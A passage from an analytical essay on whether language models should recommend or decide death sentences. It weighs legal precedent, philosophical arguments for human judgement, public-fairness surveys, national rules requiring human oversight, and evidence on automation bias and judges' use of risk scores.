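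A prosecutor who told Reed's jurors that the software had compared thousands of murders, and that they could safely leave the hard part to it, would be making the same mistake as the prosecutor in *Caldwell*. The outcome is much less clear if the judge accurately told them that a model had recommended death and that they were free to disagree. In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), jurors had learned that another jury had sentenced the same man to death for a different murder. The Supreme Court upheld their verdict by five votes to four because nobody had misled them about their role. On that reading, *Caldwell* forbids false statements about who decides, and a true statement that weakens jurors' sense of responsibility may be lawful. A defence lawyer in a federal case would do better to rely on the statute, which lets the judge exclude information at a penalty hearing if the danger of unfair prejudice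 or of misleading the jury outweighs its value.

### A record for the appeal

Gardner's appeal was also flawed. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the record sent to Florida's highest court lacked the confidential part of his report, so the state judges upheld his death sentence without reading everything the trial judge had read. Stevens wrote that the full report would have to be in the record even if there were a good reason to keep part of it from the defence.

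For a model, the full record would have to include every prompt and answer, the documents that a search program retrieved, and the exact version and settings. A court would also need a working copy of that version of the model, or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep one for as long as the prisoner is alive. Otherwise his lawyers could not test the recommendation.

The record must also show whether the judge relied on the recommendation, and a judge's own account of this is not always reliable. After *Gardner*, the Florida Supreme Court asked trial judges whether they had used undisclosed information in earlier death sentences. In *Alford v. Florida* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978), the trial judge answered that he had not, and the prisoner then tried to challenge the sentence over a confidential evaluation in the report. In *Funchess v. State* (Florida Supreme Court, 1979), the judge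 gave the same answer, but when the court asked him to clarify it, he said a confidential part of the report had been before him.

Horcasitas won partly because his judge, Lang, spoke so candidly about the video. If Lang had given ordinary reasons for the ten-and-a-half-year sentence and never mentioned the video, the appeal court would have had much less evidence that it affected his decision. A sentence will be equally hard to challenge if the judge reads a model's recommendation and never mentions it. If the judge says afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it, as the judge in *Loomis* did, the challenge may fail. An automatic log would prove that the judge had opened the recommendation, but not that it had changed her mind. Requiring her to record a provisional sentence before opening it would let the appeal court compare that sentence with the final one.

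Lawyers must usually object at the hearing as well. Horcasitas's lawyer did not, so the appeal judges could intervene only for what Arizona calls fundamental error, a demanding standard. Reed's lawyer may have no reason to object then, because researchers may find the fault in the model only when they test it years later. By that time it may be too late, even if a court agrees that the procedure was wrong. In *Schriro v. Summerlin* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prisoners whose ordinary appeals had already ended could not rely on *Ring*, even if judges had sentenced them to death under the same faulty procedure.

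## Why should a person decide whether someone is put to death?

Most of the objections so far concern faults that a later model might not have. Suppose a supplier built a model that gave the same answer however the case was worded, treated Black and white defendants alike, and chose between life and death as well as the best judges could. Nobody knows how to prove that a model meets the last condition, but assuming that one does shows which objections depend on the model's quality. Paar (2026), for example, argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. That criticism would not apply to a good enough model. Four other arguments, about responsibility, doubt, mercy and the message that a punishment sends, are meant to apply however good the model is.

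### Judging the work

The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge, even though it uses no human judgement, if it regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and its operators could protect it from hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes this as a legal version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. Volokh told an audience at Stanford that it is hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

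Kerr and Mathen (2014) test the same intuition in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* by asking what would follow if the head of the U.S. Supreme Court turned out to be a machine. Readers who think his past rulings should stand are close to Volokh's position, while those who feel cheated have to explain what the rulings lacked.

Volokh's test suits appeals on points of law, where the written opinion guides later courts and is much of what a judge produces. It suits Reed's sentence less well. American jurors write no opinion when they choose death, and a skilled writer could argue persuasively for either penalty, so winning the competition would not show that the model had chosen the right one. But if we suppose the model is perfect, we have already granted that it chooses well, and Volokh can then ask what a person would add.

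### Someone must answer for the killing

One reply is that a person can take responsibility for the sentence:

1. When a state deliberately kills someone, a person must be able to answer for the decision.
2. Answering for it means giving one's own reasons, accepting blame if they were bad, and living with the result.
3. A language model can do none of these things.
4. A model should therefore not make the decision.

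Reed's mother could ask a juror why he voted for death, and he might explain, refuse to talk or admit that he regrets it. A model would respond by generating more text. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argued in a 2026 essay that a jury's decision symbolises a willingness to be accountable for imposing a punishment.

The main objection is that people already avoid this kind of accountability. Jurors don't have to explain their votes, and American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Utah's firing squads have traditionally given one of the five shooters a blank round, so that none of them can be sure they fired a fatal shot. Chakravarti herself cites the legal historian James Whitman, who observed that a unanimous verdict lets twelve jurors take moral responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves". The public could at least identify the legislators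 who authorised a model and the officials who tested it, and voters could remove some of them.

But those officials would be answering for a policy. None of them would have decided that Reed should die, and most would never have heard of him. Twelve jurors share responsibility, but each has considered his case, and in a federal trial any one of them could have prevented the sentence. Courts fall short of the ideal, as the objection shows, but that is not evidence that a model could meet it. The argument holds even if the model is perfect, because greater accuracy does not make anyone answerable for the death.

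Requiring a person to make the decision does not forbid courts to consult a model, but someone who signs a model's sentence without thinking about it has not made the decision. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applies a similar idea to evenly balanced cases. He said in an April 2026 lecture that he would rather have a person decide them, even by tossing a coin, "so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

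### Should the decision be hard to make?

Chakravarti begins her essay with *Mercy*, a film released in January 2026 and set in a near-future Los Angeles. In the film, California has created a Mercy Capital Court run by an AI called Judge Maddox. The court examines the evidence, decides guilt and carries out the execution within 90 minutes. A police officer accused of murdering his wife starts with a "guilt score" of 97.5% and must lower it to 92% to survive.

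Even if such scores were accurate, someone would have to choose the threshold. Among 100 defendants who each scored 93%, about seven would be innocent, and this court would kill them all. Chakravarti's objection goes further, because she thinks a score is the wrong kind of answer to the question of whether the state should punish someone. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. People who condemn someone should feel the weight of possibly being wrong.
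2. That feeling leads them to ask what sort of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak.
3. A model can estimate how much uncertainty there is, but it can't feel that weight.
4. A model should therefore not condemn anyone.

She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguished judgement from calculation, which he called "reckoning". On her account of his view, a machine can calculate powerfully, but judgement requires people to deliberate about how their ethical ideals apply in a particular situation and to grapple with what others think is at stake. She also uses Whitman's history of reasonable doubt. Medieval Christian jurors feared judging and punishing because they believed those tasks belonged to God, and by the 1700s courts had adopted the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" partly to acknowledge that hesitation.

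Doubt about guilt also matters when jurors choose the penalty. In 1998 Stephen Garvey reported, from interviews with people who had served on capital juries, that lingering doubt was one of the strongest reasons for choosing a life sentence. The law gives this doubt only limited protection. In *Oregon v. Guzek* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may stop a defendant from presenting new evidence of innocence at the penalty hearing. Florida requires only eight of twelve jurors to recommend death, and Alabama ten, so four jurors with doubts in Florida, or two in Alabama, cannot prevent that recommendation.

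A critic could reply that feeling troubled is a poor safeguard. Gross and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the people American courts sentenced to death were innocent, and any doubts their jurors felt did not prevent those sentences. A court using a language model could instead require caution by rule, for example by imposing a life sentence whenever the model gave different answers to differently worded prompts. That rule would apply every time, whereas an anxious juror may give in to the others.

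If doubt matters only because it prevents mistakes, this objection succeeds, and a perfect model would need no doubt. Chakravarti also values doubt because it reminds jurors of their responsibility. The objection doesn't defeat that reason, but the reason depends on the argument from responsibility and adds little to it.

### Mercy and rules

The argument from mercy is different, because it applies even when everyone is certain of the facts:

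1. Mercy means giving someone a lighter penalty than they deserve, when they have no right to it.
2. No rule can require mercy, because anyone who met the rule's conditions would then have a right to the lighter penalty.
3. A model can only apply patterns and instructions, which work like rules.
4. A model therefore cannot show mercy.

The best objection to having a person decide comes from a dilemma that the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy set out in 1988. If there is a good reason to spare a defendant, it applies equally to everyone in his position, and sparing him is simply justice. Sparing him without such a reason is favouritism. A person may forgive one debt and collect another because the money is theirs, but a judge acts for the public and has no such freedom. On this view, a model could take account of every good reason for leniency, and nobody should want leniency granted for any other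 reason.

A language model also probably doesn't work like a rule, since it can produce a life sentence that no earlier case would have led anyone to expect. But if Reed lived only because of a random draw, nobody would have shown him mercy.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, offer some evidence about how a model responds to sympathy. They reran Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes appeal with GPT-4o. The appeal was based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the model had to decide whether to uphold the conviction. The case had four versions, which varied in both sympathy and precedent.

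| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detected | Large |
| Law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts can't establish that. Further training might have changed the result, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o.

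Posner's more plausible explanation is that AI learns from the "official story" in published judgments, which give formal reasons and leave out much of what moved the judge. The federal judges, for example, said nothing about the defendant's character. Capital juries leave even less to learn from, because jurors who spare someone usually write nothing.

The lecture also covered a follow-up experiment on choice of law, the question of which place's law governs a dispute with links to several places. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models, which the law school's account does not name, applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, by Spamann and Klerman, describes the background to the original experiment with human judges. Critics say that open-ended tests, such as asking which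 place has the "most significant relationship" to a dispute, let judges decide in biased ways. But a judge who gives an unexpected answer under such a test may be using the discretion it allows, so inconsistency is not always error.

Posner suspects that the models' consistency is a weakness. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. His challenge is fair, but experienced judges may have got used to following their sympathies, and the experiments do not show that they decided more wisely.

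Whether a model should ignore sympathy depends on the question before the court. A conviction should not depend on how likeable the defendant is, so GPT-4o was right to ignore sympathy in the war-crimes appeal, at least as a matter of law. At a capital sentencing hearing, the law allows defendants to present facts that arouse compassion, and a model that dismissed Reed's childhood as irrelevant would make a legal mistake. *Judge AI* tested only the appeal. In Chamadia's experiment, four systems chose life for a young, remorseful defendant, which suggests that models can respond to such facts when the law requires it. Researchers could test this properly by giving a model the same defendant in both settings and checking whether it ignores such facts on appeal and considers them at sentencing.

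Courts are also wary of unguided sympathy. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, an instruction that told capital jurors not to be swayed by "mere" sympathy. The majority read it as forbidding only sympathy unconnected with the evidence. A good model might follow that rule better than a juror who is moved by a defendant's appearance.

A perfect model could provide mercy if mercy is simply the right response to the facts of a person's life. But if mercy requires someone who is moved by those facts and gives up a punishment they could have imposed, a model could not provide it, however good its answers became. People who hold the second view still have to answer Murphy's charge of favouritism.

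### Punishment as a message

The philosopher Antony Duff developed the idea that punishment is a form of communication. Applied to machine sentencing, it gives this argument:

1. Punishment differs from mere harm because it conveys a community's condemnation to one of its members, and invites that person to respond.
2. Only people who belong to the community or act for it can condemn someone on its behalf.
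3. A language model does not belong to the community and does not condemn anyone.
4. A penalty that a model chose would therefore be harm without the message.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses related ideas from two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller held that a court differs from other ways of settling disputes because it lets the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. In his view, anything that makes their participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process. Jeremy Waldron wrote that legal procedure shows people respect by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

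The main objection here is that institutions often communicate without anyone considering the individual case. A speed camera can trigger a fine automatically, and the driver still understands that the community disapproves of speeding. If a legislature adopted a model and a court announced the model's sentences, the message would arguably still come from the community. A human court does not guarantee participation either, as Dupare found when his lawyer missed the hearing.

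The comparison with a speeding fine is limited because a fine's message is mild and the same for everyone. By sentencing Reed to death, a community tells him that what he did was bad enough for him to die, and it is hard to see how it could mean that if nobody in it had considered what he did. The argument is thus more persuasive for grave penalties than for small ones. But an execution ends any exchange between the community and the offender, who can no longer show by the way he lives that he has understood. Someone who values punishment as communication may therefore have a better reason to oppose the death penalty altogether than to worry about who imposes it.

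### Do people think a machine's hearing is fair?

People are more likely to obey the law when they consider its procedures fair, so public opinion matters even though it cannot settle the moral question. Chen and colleagues asked Americans about John Smith, a fictional 25-year-old who loses his case in each of three versions. In the first, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the second, the court denies him bail on a drug charge. In the third, he receives the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack during a robbery he commits.

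Each participant read one version, in which either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, using a method that people could or could not understand. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. The second study used only the bail case.

| Change in the procedure | Study 1 (2020, 1,710 people) | Study 2 (2021, 5,086 people) |
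|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Method that people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People saw the algorithm as less fair, but they still valued a hearing before it. In the second study, a hearing and an understandable method together raised perceived fairness by 0.582, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowered it. People therefore rated an algorithm with both as no less fair than a human judge with neither.

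This is encouraging for supporters of machine judges in small claims, where people often get no hearing. It helps much less in capital cases, because the defendant already has a hearing before people. Replacing that with a hearing before a machine would leave the penalty of about half a point for machine judges in place.

The first study found no clear sign that higher stakes widened the gap. The estimated gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the sample was too small to rule out a real effect, and none of the cases involved a possible death sentence.

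Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred a human judge in the bail case. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2.0%. If these estimates are right, persuading people that an algorithm was as accurate and thorough as a human judge would still leave a gap of roughly a quarter of a point. Persuading them might be difficult, since participants had already read that both kinds of judge were highly accurate. The estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify.

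The studies predate ChatGPT, and the participants were members of the public, not defendants. They were asked about an "algorithm", and people who have since used chatbots might answer differently. Perceived fairness can also be misleading, and the researchers warn that a court could hold long hearings that never change the result. Keeping a human judge may not remove the distrust, since Ric Simmons, whose work the researchers cite, found that people are sceptical of judges who rely on predictive algorithms.

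### The price of human discretion

Anyone who argues for a human decision has to account for how people have used that power. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Chen and colleagues quote, writes that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, describes American courts as deeply prejudiced against Black people, but expects AI to repeat the racism in the system it learns from. That is a good reason to distrust actual models, but it does not apply to the imaginary fair model. If such a model existed, insisting on human jurors could mean that some defendants died because of prejudice.

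Treating defendants equally regardless of the victim's race would not necessarily save lives. In the Georgia murders of middling severity that Baldus studied, a model could achieve equal treatment by recommending death in 14.4% of all cases, the rate when the victim was Black, or in 34.4%, the rate when the victim was white. The lower rate would mean recommending death for 20 fewer of every 100 defendants with white victims, but the higher rate would mean recommending it for 20 more of every 100 with Black victims.

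A court could use a fair model without giving up the human decision. It could require a jury's vote for every death sentence and rule out that sentence if the model recommended life imprisonment. People would still answer for every execution. The four arguments are much weaker against this arrangement because they mainly concern who may condemn someone to death. Supporters of the death penalty could still object to letting software overrule jurors who had heard the whole case. Appeal courts and governors can already set aside a jury's death sentence, but they are people who can be asked to defend their decisions.

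## Does human review of a model's recommendation work?

A legal requirement that a person make the final decision protects a defendant only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to reject it. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which someone must approve, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. Several governments and courts already require this, though their rules differ on how far a judge may rely on the machine.

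### Rules that require a human decision

Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), a judicial officer or other responsible person must make every decision on bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole, and "No such decision shall be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker." The law covers any system that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so it applies to language models as well as risk scores. It was still in force in June 2026.

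The Virginia General Assembly had first approved stricter wording. Its *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025) would have barred officials from deciding "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation. Governor Glenn Youngkin returned that version with amendments, and legislators passed the amended bill unanimously, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), an article in The JCR, a court reporters' magazine. A judge who signed a model's proposed sentence without reading the file would have broken the earlier rule. Under the final text, she could argue that she was involved, though the defendant could reply that she had not made the decision herself. Virginia abolished the death penalty in 2021, so the law does not affect new death sentences there.

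The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk those systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case (Springlex, 2024). Such systems are subject to duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission gives software that drafts judgments as an example, so a court can't avoid the category by using a model only for drafting. *Recital 61* (2024) adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital explains a law's purpose and does not itself create a duty. The binding articles require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much. Those duties are now due to apply from December 2027. No EU country has the death penalty, so the Act matters to capital cases mainly as an example for other countries.

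China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that forbids AI to decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use AI output only for reference and remain responsible for the decision, and both judges and parties may decline AI assistance. The rule could matter a great deal because China uses sentencing software widely and executes people. But Jiangsu's platform warns judges when they depart too far from the predicted sentence, which puts pressure on them while complying with the opinion's wording.

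In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy that bars judges and staff in the state's district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. The courts must also keep a record of each permitted use. Unlike judges in Virginia, judges in these courts may not consult a recommended sentence. The policy covers capital trials because the district judiciary includes the Sessions Courts, which try murder cases.

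International bodies have given similar non-binding advice. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts call for human oversight and treat AI as an aid to judges. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report that people are entitled to a human judge. In an earlier UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other court professionals, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their institution.

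In *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), the Computing Community Consortium, a group of American computing researchers, told the US Justice Department's research agency that AI should "never replace judicial decision-making". The group would also bar any tool with secret internal workings from sentencing, which would rule out most commercial language models. It wants courts to publish the procedure judges follow when they consider a tool's output, which most of the laws and guidelines do not specify. It also wants researchers to study how judges respond to that output.

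### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A judge might adopt a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software did not point it out. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automated advice, mostly in medicine, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

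A proposed sentence can also act as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and asked them to roll a pair of dice and treat the total as the prosecutor's demand in months. The dice were loaded to give a total of either three or nine. Although the participants had every reason to know that the total had no bearing on the case, those who rolled three gave an average sentence of about 5.3 months, and those who rolled nine gave about 7.8.

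In a choice between life and death, an anchor might have no effect on someone with a firm view but change the vote of someone who was close to undecided.

Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether defendants were guilty, and gave them advice from what they believed was an AI system either before or after they made their own judgment. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came first. The participants were not judges and nobody's liberty was at stake, but the result suggests that the timing of a recommendation matters as well as its quality.

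A reviewer also needs time. *Automate or Assist?* (Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues, 2024) studied eight American capital trials whose transcripts averaged 351,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of that length takes more than 23 hours to read, and the longest takes more than 40. A trial judge already knows much of this material, but an appeal judge does not. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript saves very little work by using the model, while one who reads only the model's summary can't find what it left out.

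### What judges did with risk scores

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave working judges a language model's proposed sentence in some cases but not others, but researchers have evidence from courts that gave judges risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that even a tool that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions, because judges may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice.

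Virginia's courts provide the closest parallel to a model's sentencing recommendation. Since 2003 they have used a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies. The legislature wanted to spare the lowest-risk quarter of those who would otherwise go to prison, so a score below a set threshold came with a recommendation for an alternative such as probation.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) compared sentencing before and after Virginia adopted the tool. In response to it, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the tool's influence faded over time.

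Part of the reason was youth, which the tool counted as a sign of risk because young people reoffend more often, but which judges treated as a reason for leniency. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges also departed from the recommendation in favour of people who were married or had jobs, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than it implied. Human review therefore brought back a legitimate mitigating factor and, it seems, a racial disparity. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the tool every time would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. It assumes that people who went to prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score, which may not be true.

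Researchers led by Yi-Jen Ho at Tulane University examined more than 50,000 convictions in the same state. They reported that the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. However, Black offenders received alternatives to jail about 6% less often than white offenders with identical scores. These figures look more favourable to the tool than Stevenson and Doleac's, but they concern the people it recommended for leniency, and a tool can help that group without much changing the overall pattern of sentencing.

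Alex Albright's work on bail in Kentucky points to the same problem with overrides. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In a later paper, Albright used the fact that judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can say they followed the official advice.

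In a capital case, an elected judge who fears looking soft might find it easier to spare someone if a model had recommended life imprisonment. But a recommendation for death could also make it easier for her to impose a death sentence she had doubts about.

The only randomised field trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. When the judge had the assessment, the decision matched its recommendation 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and found no significant difference between the two groups in false positives or false negatives about reoffending. They conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest judges rely too heavily on such tools.

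That is evidence against the fear that judges will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is less clear whether this carries over to language models. Unlike a risk score, a language model can recommend a penalty and give a page of persuasive reasons for it. Judges may also follow advice about the outcome more readily than advice about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

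### Do judges improve on the tool?

Human review is meant to let a judge follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this with members of the public who predicted defendants' behaviour. People who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so their changes to its advice made the predictions less accurate on average.

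Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) found a similar result for most of the 62 bail judges they studied. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with addresses in another state, although an out-of-state address was a poor predictor of how those people would behave.

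Some people can therefore improve on a tool's advice by using information it lacks, but the average judge did not. A capital defendant can't choose a reviewer who is good at this. In many American capital trials, the reviewers would be jurors who have never sentenced anyone, and none of these field studies included jurors.

Courts might try to monitor human review by counting how often judges reject the model's advice. An example shows why this would not work. Take the earlier invented model that recommended death for 180 people, of whom 90 should have received life. If c is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches,

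wrong death sentences after review = 90 × (1 − c)

One judge rejects recommendations almost at random, while another catches most of the bad ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong death recommendations rejected | 30% | 60% |
| Correct death recommendations rejected | 30% | 10% |
| All death recommendations rejected | 30% | 35% |
| Wrong death sentences that remain | 63 | 36 |

The two judges disagree with the model almost equally often, but judge A's review leaves 27 more people wrongly sentenced to death than judge B's, and even judge B's leaves 36. Malaysian judges followed their sentencing tool in only a third of cases, but that rate similarly can't show whether they were right to depart from it. A court couldn't measure c in capital cases either, because it has no ground truth to check against.

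Comparing reviewed recommendations with unreviewed ones is also not enough, because a defendant needs to know whether the judge would have done better with no recommendation. If judge B, working alone, would have wrongly sentenced only 20 of these people to death, using the model would have made things worse even with careful review.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, drew on such findings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) to criticize these policies generally. He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and apply their own prejudices when they intervene. Worse, in his view, a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an official who doubts that software is accurate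 enough may approve it because a person will check the output.

Oversight rules also change who gets blamed. If a judge approves a bad recommendation, the public can blame her for failing to notice, while the supplier and the officials who bought the software can point out that the decision was hers. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Albright's findings suggest that judges can also blame the software. When each side can blame the other, nobody may have to explain why the recommendation was wrong.

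Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. He thinks the public should then have a chance to review the agency's case. He does not want governments to remove the human reviewer.

Even when human review is a weak check, it can still catch gross errors, such as a death sentence for someone who was 17 at the time of the crime. Courts also differ from most of the agencies Green considers, because the defence has a lawyer whose job is to attack the recommendation and an appeal court can review the sentence. A defence lawyer with access to the prompt and the model may be a better check than the judge. That protection is lost if the court does not disclose that it used the model, or if the lawyer fails to attend, as Dupare's did.

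Evidence that judges often ignore risk scores rebuts the claim that they defer too much, but it does not rebut Green's wider point, because someone who rejects good and bad advice equally often is not usefully supervising a tool. His test is also hard to meet for capital sentences because there is no ground truth, though a court could meet it for narrower tasks with checkable answers.

### Deciding before seeing the output

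Whether human review works depends in large part on how the reviewer and the model work together, so courts could change that arrangement instead of only requiring a person to sign off on the recommendation. The main ways to change it prevent different problems.

| Design | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge records a sentence before seeing the model's | The model's penalty shaping her first view | She changes a good decision afterwards |
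| The tool asks questions and proposes no penalty | Anchoring on a proposed penalty | The questions steer her or omit something |
| The tool flags neglected mitigation or possible bias | Oversights by a tired or prejudiced reader | No flag looks like proof that nothing is missing |
| The court excludes capital cases | A machine recommendation at the penalty hearing | Police or prosecutors use a model earlier |

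Agudo's experiments support having the judge decide first. So does a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people chose how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a simulated AI. One of three methods made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these methods least, which suggests that busy judges might try to bypass them.

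The records could also show a pattern across cases. If a judge moved from life to death in twelve cases after opening the recommendation and never moved the other way, an appeal court could ask why. This design saves the court no time, because the judge still has to do all the work. A jury would be harder to include, because it would have to take a provisional vote and disclose it, and courts usually keep jury deliberations secret.

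### Questions without a penalty

Chamadia would let models give judges a checklist, which is a design of this kind. At Dupare's hearing in 2012, a model could have helped by prompting the judge to check whether anyone had tested him for a learning disability.

A judge who receives only questions from a model has no proposed penalty to anchor on, but the wording of the questions can still influence her. For example, "Why is life imprisonment inadequate?" assumes that life imprisonment is inadequate. The court could let both sides see the questions and add their own, which would also reduce the risk that the judge considers nothing beyond the list. *Bachan Singh* rejected a closed set of factors for much the same reason.

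It is also uncertain whether more questions would lead judges to weigh more facts. In a bail experiment cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. They also cite research on American trademark cases where courts listed up to thirteen factors but only two seemed to affect the result. A judge could answer every question about mitigation in writing and still base the sentence on the brutality of the crime.

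### Flags for neglected evidence and bias

A more limited tool would point out possible mistakes and leave the rest to the judge or the lawyers. Liu suggests that AI could flag decisions that depart from the usual pattern in ways that may indicate bias, so that the judge reconsiders before finalising the sentence. Liu cites evidence that the effects of training to reduce implicit bias usually wear off within hours or days, so a reminder during a specific case might work better.

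Flagging sentences that depart from the usual pattern works only if that pattern is fair. In a court that habitually punishes one group too harshly, the software would flag the judge who did not. It would be safer for the software to look for a specific problem, such as a psychiatric report that the judgment never mentions.

Komarla's platform for claims under California's Racial Justice Act gives its warnings to lawyers instead of judges. The lawyer chooses which prisoners to compare and decides whether to file the resulting report. Komarla did not let the language model do the calculations because, in research she cites, general-purpose models were only 58% accurate on statistical and causal reasoning. An error in the report could embarrass the lawyer or weaken the claim, but the tool doesn't propose a penalty.

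The study of capital trials by Wen-Yi and colleagues is the best evidence of what capital defence lawyers find useful. The researchers obtained the trial transcripts of all 47 women who were on American death rows in January 2024, and worked with the eight that their software could read most accurately. They looked for language that appealed to stereotypes about women by describing the defendant's emotions as wrong for the occasion, sexualising her, calling her evil or manipulative, or portraying her as a bad mother. Such language can matter on appeal. In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case of Brenda Andrew, an Oklahoma woman whose prosecutors had dwelt on her sex life.

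Graduate assistants with legal training spent more than 300 hours marking the eight transcripts. The researchers then trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model that scores passages instead of writing text, on seven transcripts at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It did badly by the usual standards. Depending on the theme, only 6% to 27% of the passages it flagged contained anything the assistants had marked. It found 48% of the sentences they had marked as being about emotion and 25% of those about motherhood.

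Three lawyers who had represented defendants in capital trials then read 116 passages on which the model and the assistants disagreed, without knowing whether the model or the assistants had marked each one.

| Theme | Passages read | Lawyers agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 28 | 57% |
| Evil or manipulative | 32 | 44% |
| Bad mother | 26 | 12% |
| Sexualised | 30 | 10% |

The model was most helpful with passages about emotions. It flagged 22 that the assistants had not, and the lawyers accepted 16 of them. The lawyers also noticed that the assistants often missed descriptions of a defendant as remorseless, and added a category for these. Even the model's mistakes prompted useful arguments, for example about when a prosecutor who describes a mother killing her child is stating a fact and when appealing to a stereotype. One lawyer said of the disagreements, "it helps remind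 me that I may have my own biases".

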